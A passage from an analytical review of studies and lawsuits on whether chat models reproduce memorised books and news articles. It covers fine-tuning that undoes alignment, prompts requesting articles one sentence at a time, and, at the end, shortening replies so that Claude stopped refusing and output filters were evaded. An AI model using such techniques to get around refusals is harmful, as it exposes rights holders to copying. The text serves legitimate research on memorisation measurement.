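This control is better designed than those in the newspaper and instalment studies because it keeps the whole form of the prompt. It covers only five books, but they contain 868 scenes and about 11,000 passages of 40 tokens. Any one model could have had at most five false positives, a rate below one in 2,000. At that rate, chance would explain one or two of the 3,000 Harry Potter passages. The control is therefore convincing evidence against the claim that summaries and hints alone can produce long, nearly exact matches.

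It helps less with the ROUGE-L averages. A model can retell an unseen scene from its summary and get a moderate score without producing a qualifying passage. To find out how much of the 0.460 comes from retelling, the researchers would have to subtract the score the same prompts produce on unseen books.

The models could also have learned more about the older novels than about the new ones. A model never trained on the text of *Harry Potter* would still have encountered its plot, characters and famous lines in reviews, study guides and fan sites. Summaries and hints might help it combine these, which it could not do with a novel published after its training. Duarte and colleagues recognise this problem and used another model, GPT-5 mini, to judge whether each summary and set of hints for the first Harry Potter novel was detailed enough for a model with only a general knowledge of the book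 to reproduce its wording. It flagged 6.2% of the summaries and 4.0% of the sets of hints. The researchers argue that more than 2,500 of Claude's passages would remain even if they discarded 10%.

That check relies on one model's judgement of one book, and it could miss some leakage, because a summary could supply a dozen useful words without making an exact reconstruction possible. It would be more informative to measure the overlap between each summary and its passage, and to test whether closer summaries led to better extraction. Liu and colleagues later ran such a test on their own method. But background knowledge probably does not explain thousands of passages in which at least 35 of 40 tokens match. As in the earlier studies, the matches do not show which copy of the text the model learned from.

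GPT-4.1 reproduced the obscure classics less well than the famous ones, even though it received the same kinds of summaries and hints for both. This is some further evidence that the prompts were not supplying the text. The researchers also repeated the experiment on OLMo 2 32B and found many matches in the public-domain books, some in the copyrighted ones and none in the five new novels. They inferred that the public-domain books were in the model's training data because a corpus they identify as its main source includes Project Gutenberg, but they did not search that corpus for each passage.

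## How many matching words count: the dispute over a fine-tuned model and 81 books

RECAP gave summaries to models without fine-tuning them. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (March 2026), Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned models to expand summaries into full prose. They reported that these models reproduced up to 85–90% of copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Cooper replied in September 2026 that the measurement behind this figure is invalid because it pools matches as short as five words from thousands of outputs. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* also found single matches of more than 400 words, which Cooper accepts as genuine. Both sides therefore agree that the models had memorised parts of some books but disagree about how much. On average, long matches make up only a small part of the pooled figure.

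### Training a model to expand summaries

Fine-tuning can undo some effects of alignment. In a 2025 study, Nasr and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make ChatGPT continue a text instead of replying as a chatbot. They then recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training. They prompted it with random text or the actual opening of a passage, and counted only matches of at least 50 tokens.

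Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn summaries of book excerpts back into the original text, a task that a company selling writing software might want a model to do. To make the training data, they cut books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarise each one at half its length, keeping the order of events.

The test set held 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. For 30 of the books, the researchers fine-tuned each model on other books by the same author. For the other 51, they used only novels by Haruki Murakami, who wrote none of them. For each excerpt, they gave the model a summary and collected 100 outputs, so a book of 300 excerpts yielded 30,000 outputs per model.

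Given the same kind of prompt, GPT-4o without fine-tuning scored 7.4% on average and never matched more than 26 words in a row. The fine-tuned models averaged 35.2% on the first group of books and 48.5% on the second. This comparison measures the effect of fine-tuning, so it does not show whether asking for a book one excerpt at a time recovers more than asking for it directly.

### How the pooled score works

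The researchers compare each output with the whole book and find every run of at least five consecutive matching words. They remove any stretch of five or more words that also appears in the prompt, and keep the rest of the run only if it still has at least five words. Then they mark the remaining matching words in the book. The score is the share of the book's words marked for at least one output.

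An invented passage of 30 words shows how this can add up: "Marta climbed the stairs to the clock room with a lamp in one hand. At the top of the tower she sat down and waited for the rain to stop." The prompt summarises it as "Marta carries a lamp up to the clock room in the tower and waits there until the rain ends." Five of the 100 outputs contain the following sentences.

| Sentence in the output | Matching run | Words marked in the passage |
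| --- | --- | --- |
| Marta climbed the stairs to bed. | Marta climbed the stairs to | 1–5 |
| She went up slowly, a lamp in one hand, and listened. | a lamp in one hand | 10–14 |
| At the top of the tower the door was locked. | At the top of the tower | 15–20 |
| Marta sat down and waited for her brother. | sat down and waited for | 22–26 |
| They stood in the doorway and waited for the rain to stop. | and waited for the rain to stop | 24–30 |

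Together these sentences mark 25 of the 30 words, a score of 83%, although no output matches more than seven words in a row. Words 10 to 20 are all marked, forming a block of 11 words that no single output contains in full.

Something similar happens with real books. GPT-4o scored 47.2% on John Grisham's *The Client*, but its longest match in a single output was 20 words. It scored 53.8% on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *Between the World and Me*, where its longest match was 354 words. The scores are close, but there is strong evidence of memorisation only for the second book. Of 243 combinations of book and model, Cooper counted 24 with scores between 20% and 51% and no match longer than 20 words.

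### The long matches

The longest match in a single output was 467 words, from GPT-4o's version of *The Hunger Games*. The prompts asked for excerpts of at most about 500 words, so a match could not have been much longer. DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced 406 words of an essay by Joan Didion. Nobody disputes that matches of this length show memorisation.

A revised version of the paper, apparently later than the one Cooper read, breaks the pooled score down by the length of the matching run. Liu and colleagues assigned each marked word to the longest run that contained it.

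| | Fine-tuned on the same author | Fine-tuned on Murakami |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average pooled score | 35.2% | 48.5% |
| Share from runs of 5–9 words | 89.8% | 76.6% |
| Share from runs of 10–19 words | 6.7% | 11.7% |
| Share from runs of 20–49 words | 1.8% | 6.1% |
| Share from runs of 50 words or more | 1.7% | 5.6% |

The usual minimum of 50 tokens, or about 37 words, falls within the 20–49 word band. On these figures, matches at least that long cover roughly 3% to 6% of an average book in the Murakami group and about 1% in the other group.

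A few books are far above the average. With GPT-4o, runs of at least 50 words cover 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 44% each of *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*. With Gemini, they cover 42% of *Sapiens*. The claim that a model can reproduce most of a book therefore still holds for *Coraline* under this much stricter count. Even the looser pooled score reached 85% or more for only three of the 243 combinations of book and model.

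### Whether chance could produce the short matches

Five words is even shorter than the eight-word minimum in the newspaper study. Cooper adds that the software splits contractions, so "don't" counts as two words, and that a phrase occurring six times in a book is marked all six times even if the model wrote it only once.

In the revised paper, Liu and colleagues estimate how much of the score could be due to chance. On average, one book covered 0.9% of an unrelated book, while the fine-tuned models' outputs for one book covered 11.1% of an unrelated book. Much of that increase probably comes from the volume of text, since 100 outputs per excerpt add up to about 100 times the length of a book.

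These comparisons used the 30 books from the same-author group. Subtracting the 11.1% from that group's average score of 35.2% leaves about 24 percentage points, so chance matches with common phrases do not explain most of the score.

But the same figures support one of Cooper's suspicions, that fine-tuning can raise the score without any memorisation of the book in question. On those 30 books, GPT-4o without fine-tuning averaged 7.0% with prompts that described the right book, while the fine-tuned models scored higher with prompts that described the wrong one. Training on novels seems to make a model write more of the phrases that novels have in common.

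### Whether the summaries supplied the words

In the Marta example, the prompt already contained the name, the lamp, the tower and the rain. The trimming step removes nothing, because no match shares five consecutive words with the summary. Cooper ran the researchers' code on an invented scene about two hobbits. The summary included both names and their destination, but an eight-word match still counted. The released code also prompted GPT-4o to cover every sentence of the summary in order, which makes such matches more likely.

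In the revised paper, Liu and colleagues tested for leakage by measuring how closely each summary resembled its excerpt and checking whether closer summaries led to longer matches. The summaries contained 57% of the excerpts' proper nouns on average, and about 20% of their content words. Across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, the correlations were all within 0.09 of zero.

This is good evidence that leakage does not produce the long matches, but Cooper had never claimed that it did. The test used only the longest match for each excerpt, so a closer summary could still lead to many more five-word matches in the other outputs without changing the longest match.

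Another result counts against leakage as an explanation for the long matches. Among GPT-4o's matches of more than 20 words, 39.9% came from a different part of the book than the one the prompt described, and a summary of one scene can hardly supply the exact wording of another. One excerpt of Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* appeared in response to 23 different prompts.

### What the other controls show

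The researchers' main argument is that fine-tuning reactivates text the models memorised in their original training. A model fine-tuned on Murakami reproduced long passages by authors with very different styles, so it cannot simply have learned to imitate those authors. Replacing Murakami with randomly chosen authors changed the pooled scores by only about 3% on average. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are in the public domain, gave similar results on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. The result depended far more on the book tested than on the books used for fine-tuning.

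Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 5,736 machine-written stories and retested them on *The Handmaid's Tale*. GPT-4o's pooled score was 19.4%, compared with 72.3% after fine-tuning on Murakami and 6.3% without fine-tuning. Its longest match was 18 words, compared with 425 after fine-tuning on Murakami. They concluded that learning to expand summaries could not explain the extraction, because the synthetic stories had taught the same task.

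The version that Cooper read described the synthetic result as "near-zero extraction". Cooper objects that 19.4% cannot count as close to zero in a control and as memorisation of almost a fifth of a book in the main experiment. That phrase fits GPT-4o's long matches better than its pooled score. It fits Gemini and DeepSeek less well, since Gemini still produced a 64-word match and DeepSeek a 90-word one.

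The gap between 19.4% and 72.3% is still large. Cooper suggests that training on real novels could make a model better at turning a detailed summary into a novelist's wording. That may explain part of the gap, but not the 425-word match.

The missing experiment is a negative control that runs the whole procedure on books published after the models' training, as RECAP did with five novels. The chance estimate can't replace this control because it used prompts about a different book. Nor can the synthetic-story experiment, which changed the fine-tuning data and tested a book that the models had probably seen.

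Atwood's sequel, *The Testaments*, can serve as a rough control, though the model may have memorised some of it too. GPT-4o fine-tuned on Murakami scored 37.4% on it, with only two matches of more than 20 words. The author, the fine-tuning and the type of prompt were the same as for *The Handmaid's Tale*, so the 35-point gap between the two books probably reflects memorisation. But the sequel's result also shows that a book can score 37.4% with hardly any long matches.

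Llama 3.1 405B provides some of the researchers' best evidence, because Meta released versions from before and after chat training. The earlier version scored as high as 92.0% and reproduced up to 2,680 words in a row. The chat version scored between 10.5% and 24.5% on the books tested, and fine-tuning raised this to between 49.7% and 80.3%. The pooled scores have the same weaknesses as before, but the 2,680-word match shows that the original model had memorised a lot of text. This supports the view that alignment hides memorised text without removing it.

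Their finding that the three main models reproduced largely the same words is harder to interpret. They attribute the overlap to shared training data, but all three models also received the same summaries and would tend to produce the same common phrases.

The researchers also tried to establish how the books had entered the models' training data. They searched for the 50 longest matches from each book in two large collections of web text. About 61% had no exact match, but this fell to 26% when they ignored differences in capitals and punctuation, such as curly quotation marks. Even then, about 13% of matches longer than 150 words were missing. Since 80 of the 81 books appear in at least one of two well-known pirated collections, the researchers suspect the models were trained on complete copies. That is plausible, but the two web collections do not cover the whole web.

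### Cost and loose fragments

Liu and colleagues suggest that such outputs could replace the originals, and ask why anyone would pay for a text that a model can supply. Cooper answers that the pooled matches are scattered through other text and may be out of order, so only someone with the book could find and assemble them. Writing the prompts also requires the book, because the summaries they use come from its text.

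This is a convincing objection to treating the pooled score as the share of a book that a reader could obtain. It is weaker for *Coraline*, where many outputs contain whole pages of the real text, but even there a reader without the book would have to work out which of the 100 outputs for each excerpt was right. Nobody tested whether summaries from another source, such as a study guide, would work.

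Cooper estimates that generating the GPT-4o outputs for all 81 books cost about $14,400 at list prices, or $11,500 with a bulk discount. That is $140 to $180 per book, not much more than the $120 that Ahmed and colleagues spent on the first Harry Potter novel with Claude. But the method Ahmed and colleagues used produced nearly all of that book in order and needed only its opening words.

Cooper has a professional interest in how researchers measure memorisation, having co-written several papers that use longer minimum matches, including the study by Ahmed and colleagues. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues acknowledge in *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?* (2026) that their claims depend entirely on their measurement procedure. Mark Lemley, a frequent co-author, disclosed in Lemley and Cooper that he had represented defendants in AI copyright cases, including ones against Meta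 and Anthropic, but had no clients as of July 2026. Cooper was not defending the AI companies in the note, and accepts that fine-tuning could plausibly reveal huge amounts of memorised text. Cooper wrote it because current or prospective plaintiffs were looking to cite the fine-tuning paper as evidence.

Liu and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply. The revised paper includes the breakdown by length that Cooper had found missing, but does not mention the critique.

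### What 100 attempts do to a claim

If one query succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* independent queries all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.01, one query has a 1% chance of success, 100 queries have a 63% chance and 230 have about a 90% chance. The table also includes 30,000 queries, the number of outputs for a book of 300 excerpts.

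| Chance per query | 1 query | 100 queries | 30,000 queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% | 95% |
| 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.1% | 26% |

Repeated sampling is a legitimate way to find memorised text. If a model produces 200 consecutive words of a novel once in 100 attempts, it has memorised them, because 100 attempts are far too few to produce such a match by accident. But a five-word phrase that appears in only one output in 10,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 30,000 outputs. A match that would be surprising in one output may therefore mean very little in a pooled score, unless a control book receives the same number of attempts.

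Pooling also hides how often a passage appears. Liu and colleagues mark a word the same way whether one output contains it or all 100 do. Someone trying to extract the passage would need about 100 queries on average in the first case and one in the second.

### Estimating the chance of a near-verbatim match

Researchers with access to a model's token probabilities can calculate the chance of an exact match by running the original passage through the model once, without generating any text.

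A passage may have many near-verbatim versions, and the chance of producing any one of them is the sum of their probabilities. For the passage from *The Great Gatsby* about Tom and Daisy, an older Llama model gave the exact text a probability of 14.3%, a version ending in an ellipsis 14.8%, and another close version 6.7%. These three versions alone give a 35.8% chance of a near-verbatim match.

Checking every possible version is impractical because replacing up to two tokens in a 50-token passage allows more than a trillion versions, even with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Sampling is unbiased but slow, since a reliable estimate of a probability near 0.1% requires about 100,000 outputs.

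*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (March 2026), another paper co-written by Cooper, presents a method that needs less computation. It adapts beam search, the technique used to regenerate the Harry Potter novel from Llama 3.1 70B. The program keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step and extends each with its 40 most likely next tokens. At the last step it has up to 800 complete continuations and the exact probability of each.

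The researchers keep the versions found by the search that differ from the true text by at most five tokens, counting insertions, deletions and replacements, and add up their probabilities. The sum is a minimum for the total probability of all such versions, because the search may have discarded some. For the Gatsby passage it was 71.6%, five times the probability of the exact text. The search takes about as much computation as generating 20 outputs.

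The search works because memorised text is predictable. To reach the study's threshold of 0.1%, a 50-token continuation needs an average probability of about 87% per token. Its tokens are therefore nearly always among the model's most likely, so the search usually keeps it in each round.

The researchers tested OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data.

| Method | Exact matches | Up to five tokens different |
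| --- | --- | --- |
| The single greedy continuation | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Allowing small differences and considering multiple continuations together raised the measured rate about fourfold. On 5,000 newer Wikipedia passages, the rates stayed close to zero at every tolerance. The looser standard therefore detected more memorised text without the false positives that make five-word matches hard to interpret.

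The gain was larger for *The Great Gatsby* with Llama 2 70B. The method found 1,606 passages that the exact probability test had missed. For 1,289 of them, the exact text could not appear because at least one of its tokens was not among the 40 that the decoding rule allowed. The differences from the exact text were often trivial. In one case the model put a space after a dash, and that version had a probability of 77.7%.

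This method could help settle part of the dispute. DeepSeek-V3.1's weights are public, so researchers could fine-tune the model again, prompt it with the summaries and calculate the probability of each passage, with books published after its training as a control. They cannot apply the method in the same way to GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro, because it needs more information about token probabilities than those models' developers normally provide.

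## Prompts as evidence: The New York Times against OpenAI

On 27 December 2023, *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement and attached text from GPT-4 as evidence that the model had memorised its articles. In 100 examples, the newspaper gave GPT-4 the beginning of an article and let it continue. In two conversations with ChatGPT, the user asked for an article one piece at a time. OpenAI replied that the prompts were deceptive and that ordinary users hardly ever see such copying. OpenAI's expert later found 24 verbatim copies in 20 million logged conversations. According to OpenAI, the publishers' experts sent over 250 million prompts and obtained parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works. The court had not ruled by early November 2026.

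### Openings and next sentences

The New York Times' *Complaint* (2023) states that GPT-4 recites large parts of an investigation into taxi loans "with minimal prompting", but the prompt was about 310 words long. It appears in Exhibit J, which contains the 100 examples (The New York Times, 2023). For each one, the newspaper split an article in two, gave GPT-4 the first part and compared the reply with the second. This is a version of the prefix-suffix test, but the prefixes vary greatly, even in the first five examples.

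| Article | Words of the article in the prompt | Longest exact run in the reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apple's overseas factories (2012) | about 240 | about 340 words |
| Taxi loans (2019) | about 310 | about 60 words |
| Russian bounties in Afghanistan (2020) | 21 | about 150 words |
| Giant hornets (2020) | about 215 | about 110 words |
| A facial-recognition company (2020) | 7 | over 80 words |

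All five runs are well above the usual minimum of 50 tokens, or about 37 words. A seven-word prompt cannot have revealed the next 80 words, so GPT-4 had clearly memorised that passage. But the newspaper chose the examples, so they do not show how often GPT-4 would reproduce passages from other articles.

The two ChatGPT conversations are decomposition prompts. In one, the user complained that a paywall was blocking "Snow Fall", a 2012 feature about an avalanche, and asked for the first paragraph, then for more. In the other, the user asked what the critic Pete Wells had thought of Guy Fieri's restaurant in Times Square, requested the opening paragraphs of the review, and then asked four times for the next sentence. Neither user supplied any of the article's text, unlike the researchers who tested newspaper articles sentence by sentence.

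ChatGPT's four answers about the restaurant were all real passages from the review, but only two were the correct next sentence. The first answer skipped ahead to a passage comparing the restaurant to conceptual art, and the second correctly gave the line after it, about a marshmallow that tasted like fish. The review then asks whether Fieri finished "that blue drink", but ChatGPT's third answer was an earlier passage asking whether he had tried the drink, perhaps because the two lines are so similar. The fourth correctly gave the sentence after that earlier passage.

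These conversations show that asking for small pieces can work without special software or a copy of the article. The complaint includes no attempt to get either article in one piece, so the conversations don't show whether this works better than a direct request.

The complaint also includes examples from Bing Chat and ChatGPT's browsing feature, but these are not evidence of memorisation, because both products put the text of articles they find on the web into the model's prompt. One Bing Chat answer quoted at length from an article published in October 2023, six months after the training data ended. The model could copy that article from its prompt without having memorised it.

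### The quarrel over Exhibit J

In January 2024, OpenAI called such copying a "rare bug" and suggested that the Times had manipulated its prompts and picked the best results from many attempts, as Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI later moved to dismiss parts of the case and, in a passage reproduced in The Decoder's *The New York Times allegedly paid someone to hack OpenAI's models*, accused the newspaper of paying someone to "hack" its products. It said this person had needed tens of thousands of attempts and "deceptive prompts", and had fed the model portions of the articles.

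OpenAI also objected that the Times had not disclosed its settings or whether it had used a system prompt. Its motion, reproduced in HackerNoon's *Because It Cannot Sue ChatGPT for Mimicry*, adds that the articles were between two and a half and 12 years old when the newspaper sued, and that few subscribers would therefore be looking for them. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI's Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024), the Times answered in March 2024 that the first few words or sentences of an article were enough of a prompt.

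The exhibit partly supports both sides, because some prompts contain a few words and others several paragraphs. The number of attempts matters for judging how typical the outputs are, but hardly matters for judging whether GPT-4 had memorised the text, because even tens of thousands of attempts would not produce 150 matching words by accident. An undisclosed system prompt would be a more serious problem if it contained the article, but OpenAI did not claim that it did. Its example was an instruction to act like a Times reporter and reproduce articles verbatim.

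In a 2024 letter to the court, OpenAI asked for the settings and account details behind the exhibit. It argued that the difficulty of obtaining the outputs was relevant to whether ChatGPT would draw readers away from the newspaper. The New York Times agreed to provide the underlying facts but withheld its consultant's confidential communications with its lawyers.

The two sides were still arguing about this two years later. In March 2026, OpenAI asked Magistrate Judge Ona Wang to order the Times to hand over the prompts and outputs and to let OpenAI question the consultant under oath (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit*, 2026).

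OpenAI may once have had its own record of the attempts. The News Plaintiffs (2026), meaning the Times and the other publishers suing OpenAI, say that OpenAI searched the logs of its developer interface for the Exhibit J examples shortly after the complaint, and that it has since destroyed nearly all of those logs. The search results are redacted in the public version of their filing.

### How often it happens and how much a tester can recover

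The publishers now claim rights in 10.8 million articles. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that both sides moved for summary judgment, a decision without a trial, on 4 September 2026. The table gives the main test results from OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The figures for the publishers' experts also come from OpenAI's account of their work.

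| Who ran the test | What they tested | Result, according to OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's expert | 20 million logged ChatGPT conversations | 24 verbatim copies (0.00012%) |
| OpenAI's expert | Prompts about 710 randomly chosen works, over 68,000 outputs | No copying |
| OpenAI's expert | Over 9,400 adversarial prompts aimed at 19 works | On average 2.3% of a work's content |
| Experts for the Times, Daily News and Ziff Davis | Over 250 million prompts, including to non-public models | Partial text from under 2.6% of works, averaging under 4.4% of each |

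The log search estimates how often copying occurs in ordinary use of ChatGPT. Nearly all of those conversations presumably have nothing to do with old news articles. If 2,000 of the 20 million users had asked for the text of an article, and all 24 copies had come from those requests, the rate among them would be 1.2%, 10,000 times the rate OpenAI reports. The true number of such requests is unknown, so the log figure cannot be used to estimate how likely ChatGPT is to comply with one.

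A tiny rate can also produce many copies. OpenAI's figure implies about 12,000 in every ten billion conversations. That may still be too few to hurt a newspaper's sales, as OpenAI argues, but it would not mean that the model cannot reproduce the articles.

OpenAI says the publishers' experts found similarly low rates in logs, from 0.000002% for The Intercept to 0.00011% for the Times and the Daily News group. The Intercept's rate would amount to less than half a conversation in 20 million, so its expert must have searched more logs or counted differently. OpenAI says the longest copies found were 29 and 43 words long. Only the 43-word copy would meet the 50-token minimum.

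The tests with deliberate prompts measure what a determined person can recover. OpenAI calls the publishers' 250 million prompts extreme, but spread evenly over 10.8 million articles, they would come to only about 23 per article. OpenAI's expert sent nearly 500 prompts for each of the 19 works in the adversarial test.

Multiplying the publishers' two percentages gives about 0.1% of the text, assuming articles of equal length. That share is small, but 2.6% of ten million articles would still be 260,000. The averages also include a lot of material that nobody would expect a model to memorise. According to OpenAI, the Times published two-thirds of its works in the case before 1981, and the publishers' claims cover sports results from 1941 and a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics. Exhibit J includes far better-known articles. Academic tests likewise found more memorised text in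 articles from the lawsuit than in arbitrary ones.

The 710-work sample could also have missed articles that ChatGPT can reproduce. If ChatGPT could reproduce four articles in every thousand, a random sample of 710 would include none of them about 6% of the time. Finding none therefore shows that such articles are uncommon, but doesn't rule them out.

OpenAI compares the average of 4.4% with *Authors Guild v. Google*, a 2015 case in which the court allowed Google to display snippets of books even though the authors' experts had extracted 16% of one book. The comparison favours OpenAI because the figures for individual articles can be much higher than the average. Some of the tests used models that the public cannot access. Those tests can show what training has encoded in the weights, but a ChatGPT user might never obtain the same text.

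### The log sample

In July 2026, the News Plaintiffs asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations at all. They had asked for 120 million, covering December 2022 to November 2024, and say they accepted the smaller sample because OpenAI had misled them about how hard its logs were to search.

OpenAI then replaced more than a million of the selected conversations because it had deleted them, and another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The second group was less than 4% of the sample, but the publishers put the total replaced at over two million, or 10%. The replacements alone probably did not change the result much. To raise the count from 24 to 240, the two million original conversations would have to contain another 216 copies, a rate 90 times that of the whole sample. That could happen only if people deleted conversations with copied articles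 far more often than others.

Redactions could have hidden more copied text. OpenAI first delivered the sample in December 2025 with over 19 billion words or details blacked out, an average of about 950 per conversation. Judge Wang called that version "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January 2026, but the publishers say it still hides names and web domains, which makes their articles harder to find. One missing name in the middle of a 40-word copy would split it into two shorter matches that a search might ignore.

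The publishers' best objection concerns a filter that OpenAI introduced to block the reproduction of protected text. Conversations recorded after its introduction show what reached users, but they understate what the model would have written without the filter. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million conversations from before the filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The publishers say these older logs contain no answers based on live web pages. This makes them a better test of memorisation, although an expert would still have to exclude conversations in which the user had pasted in the article. OpenAI's September brief does not give a separate rate for conversations before the filter.

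OpenAI had opposed releasing the older conversations. In letters the publishers quote, it called them "non-representative" and said they came from "the same universe of conversation data" as the 20 million. It also defended its redactions as necessary for privacy. OpenAI had argued in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that producing even the 20 million conversations was disproportionate, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's order in January 2026.

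The publishers also accuse OpenAI of claiming for two years that it could not search its logs for their articles when it already had tools to do so. Much of the testimony behind this accusation is under seal. But Varona (2026) reported in *OpenAI Witness Was Unprepared In IP MDL Depo, Judge Finds* that Wang found OpenAI's witness on the subject had been unprepared and the company's lawyers had impeded the questioning with repeated objections.

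OpenAI still relied on the sample in its brief of 23 October. It repeated the figure of 24 and said that the publishers were confusing training with web browsing, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) summarises the publishers' own brief from that day, in which they argued that OpenAI had copied whole articles for training without a fair-use justification. If Stein accepts that argument, the publishers could win on training even if ChatGPT almost never reproduces an article. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reported on 2 November that the court had not yet ruled.

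### Song lyrics in Munich

A German court has already decided a case that involved much simpler prompts. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including Helene Fischer's "Atemlos". ChatGPT had produced recognisable lyrics when simply asked for them. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour.

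OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular texts and that users are responsible for what their prompts produce. The court rejected both arguments. It compared the lyrics with the outputs and concluded that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence, so they had to be present in the weights. The court treated this as a reproduction under copyright law, separate from the reproduction in ChatGPT's answers. The text counted as a reproduction even though it existed only as numerical values, because a machine could make it perceptible again. The court held OpenAI responsible for the outputs because the prompts had been so simple.

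German and EU law allow some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The court accepted that this exception could cover preparing training data, but not the lasting presence of whole lyrics in a model.

Song lyrics are easy to extract because they are short and appear often in training data, since many websites carry the same words. A prompt that requests a song by title also contains almost none of its lyrics. Most articles in the Times case have none of these advantages.

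The judgment was not final when the court issued it, and OpenAI could appeal to the Munich Higher Regional Court. OpenAI said at the time that it disagreed with the ruling and was considering its next steps.

### When a model contains a copy

American law defines a copy as an object from which someone can perceive or reproduce a work, directly or with the help of a machine. A hard drive that stores a book clearly qualifies. A language model is harder to classify because it can assign some probability, however small, to almost any text. If any chance of producing a text were enough, a model would count as a copy of almost every book, including books it was not trained on.

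Lemley and Cooper therefore expect courts to find a copy in the weights only when the text is easy to extract. On that approach, the first Harry Potter novel would be a strong candidate in Llama 3.1 70B, which regenerated nearly all of it from six tokens. *The Da Vinci Code* would be much less certain, because a user could extract only a small part of it, even though the same model had memorised most of it.

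Deciding what counts as straightforward is difficult. A court could consider the number of attempts, the amount of original text in the prompt or the skill the user needs, and these criteria can lead to different conclusions. Anyone can ask for the next sentence of a restaurant review. Giving GPT-4 the first 310 words of an article is just as easy, but the user must already have those words.

Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model becomes a copy of a text when it memorises that text in training, so even a hostile user's prompts only reveal what is already in the weights. On this view, 24 copies in 20 million conversations are very little evidence of whether GPT-4 contains the articles, while the publishers' 250 million prompts are a legitimate way to find out. Cooper co-wrote both papers, and their positions can be reconciled, since one concerns what a model has encoded and the other how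 courts are likely to treat it.

The choice between them matters because American courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, which could include a model if its weights count as one. A court that found a copy in the weights would still have to decide whether fair use excused it.

The Munich court started from the weights, but the lyrics were also easy to extract, so it did not have to decide whether presence in the weights is enough for a finding of copying. The Times case could force a court to decide this. GPT-4 continued the facial-recognition article from seven words, which would support a finding of copying even if the text must also be easy to extract. If an article's text could be extracted only after many attempts on a model that the public cannot use, the publishers would have to persuade the court that the article's presence in the weights is enough.

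## What the cases share and where they differ

All five technical studies recovered some memorised text from chat models, but they differed in how much of that text they supplied and how long a match had to be to count. Su, Vellore and colleagues (2024) reported the newspaper experiment in *Extracting Memorized Training Data via Decomposition*.

| Case | Each prompt asks for | True text supplied | Smallest match counted | Reference text | Negative control | Direct request measured alongside |
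| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newspaper articles | The next sentence | The sentence before it; in the last round, all earlier sentences | One sentence of eight words | The newspapers' own articles | 2024 articles, first round only | No |
| Repeated word | One word, over and over | None | 50 tokens, exact | Nine terabytes of web text | None for the prompt; newer news articles helped to set the 50-token limit | Yes, on 1,000 passages that repetition had already recovered |
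| Book instalments | The next part of the book | Part of the opening sentence or two | 100 words, near-verbatim | One copy of each book | One 2025 novel, which failed the opening test | Only the opening test |
| RECAP | A whole scene | The scene's first sentence, plus a summary and hints | 40 tokens, up to five different | One copy of each book | Full procedure on five 2025 novels | Yes, on the same scenes |
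| Fine-tuned models | A passage of 300–500 words | No deliberate quotation, but a summary half as long as the passage | Five words | One copy of each book | None on unseen books | No |

Two of the studies set very low minimum lengths for a match, even though their prompts revealed much of the content. Su et al. quoted the article itself and accepted sentences as short as eight words, while Liu et al. summarised each passage in detail and counted matches as short as five words. Ahmed et al. and Nasr et al. supplied almost nothing and required far longer matches. Duarte et al. supplied a great deal, but they gave the same help on novels that the models could not have seen. Because the standards differ so much, ranking the methods by their headline percentages would be meaningless.

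Cooper and colleagues propose a rule that could put results like these on one scale. Researchers run the same prompts on *N* comparable texts that the model has never seen, and score every output. For a chosen false-positive rate α, they set *K* to α(*N* + 1), rounded down. A text counts as memorised only if it scores higher than the *K*-th highest score among the unseen texts. Su and colleagues had 900 newer *New York Times* articles, so with α at 1%, *K* would be 9, and an older article would have to score higher than the ninth-highest newer one. The false-positive rate applies to each article separately, so if the model had memorised none of the 3,723 older articles, the rule would still wrongly flag about 37 of them.

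Only two of the studies included direct requests for the same passages they sought with indirect prompts, and one of those used passages it had already extracted. The evidence on why indirect prompts recover more therefore comes largely from smaller comparisons within each study.

### Small requests and refusals

Su and colleagues tentatively suggested that a chat model that refuses to print an article might still supply one sentence, because people often quote single sentences. They took the idea from earlier research in which users split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions.

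The best evidence for it comes from early trials by Ahmed and colleagues, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped refusing after they cut the maximum reply from 1,000 tokens to 250. Even this evidence is ambiguous, because they describe shorter replies both as a way to avoid refusals and as a way past output filters, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a long reply triggers a refusal or a filter.

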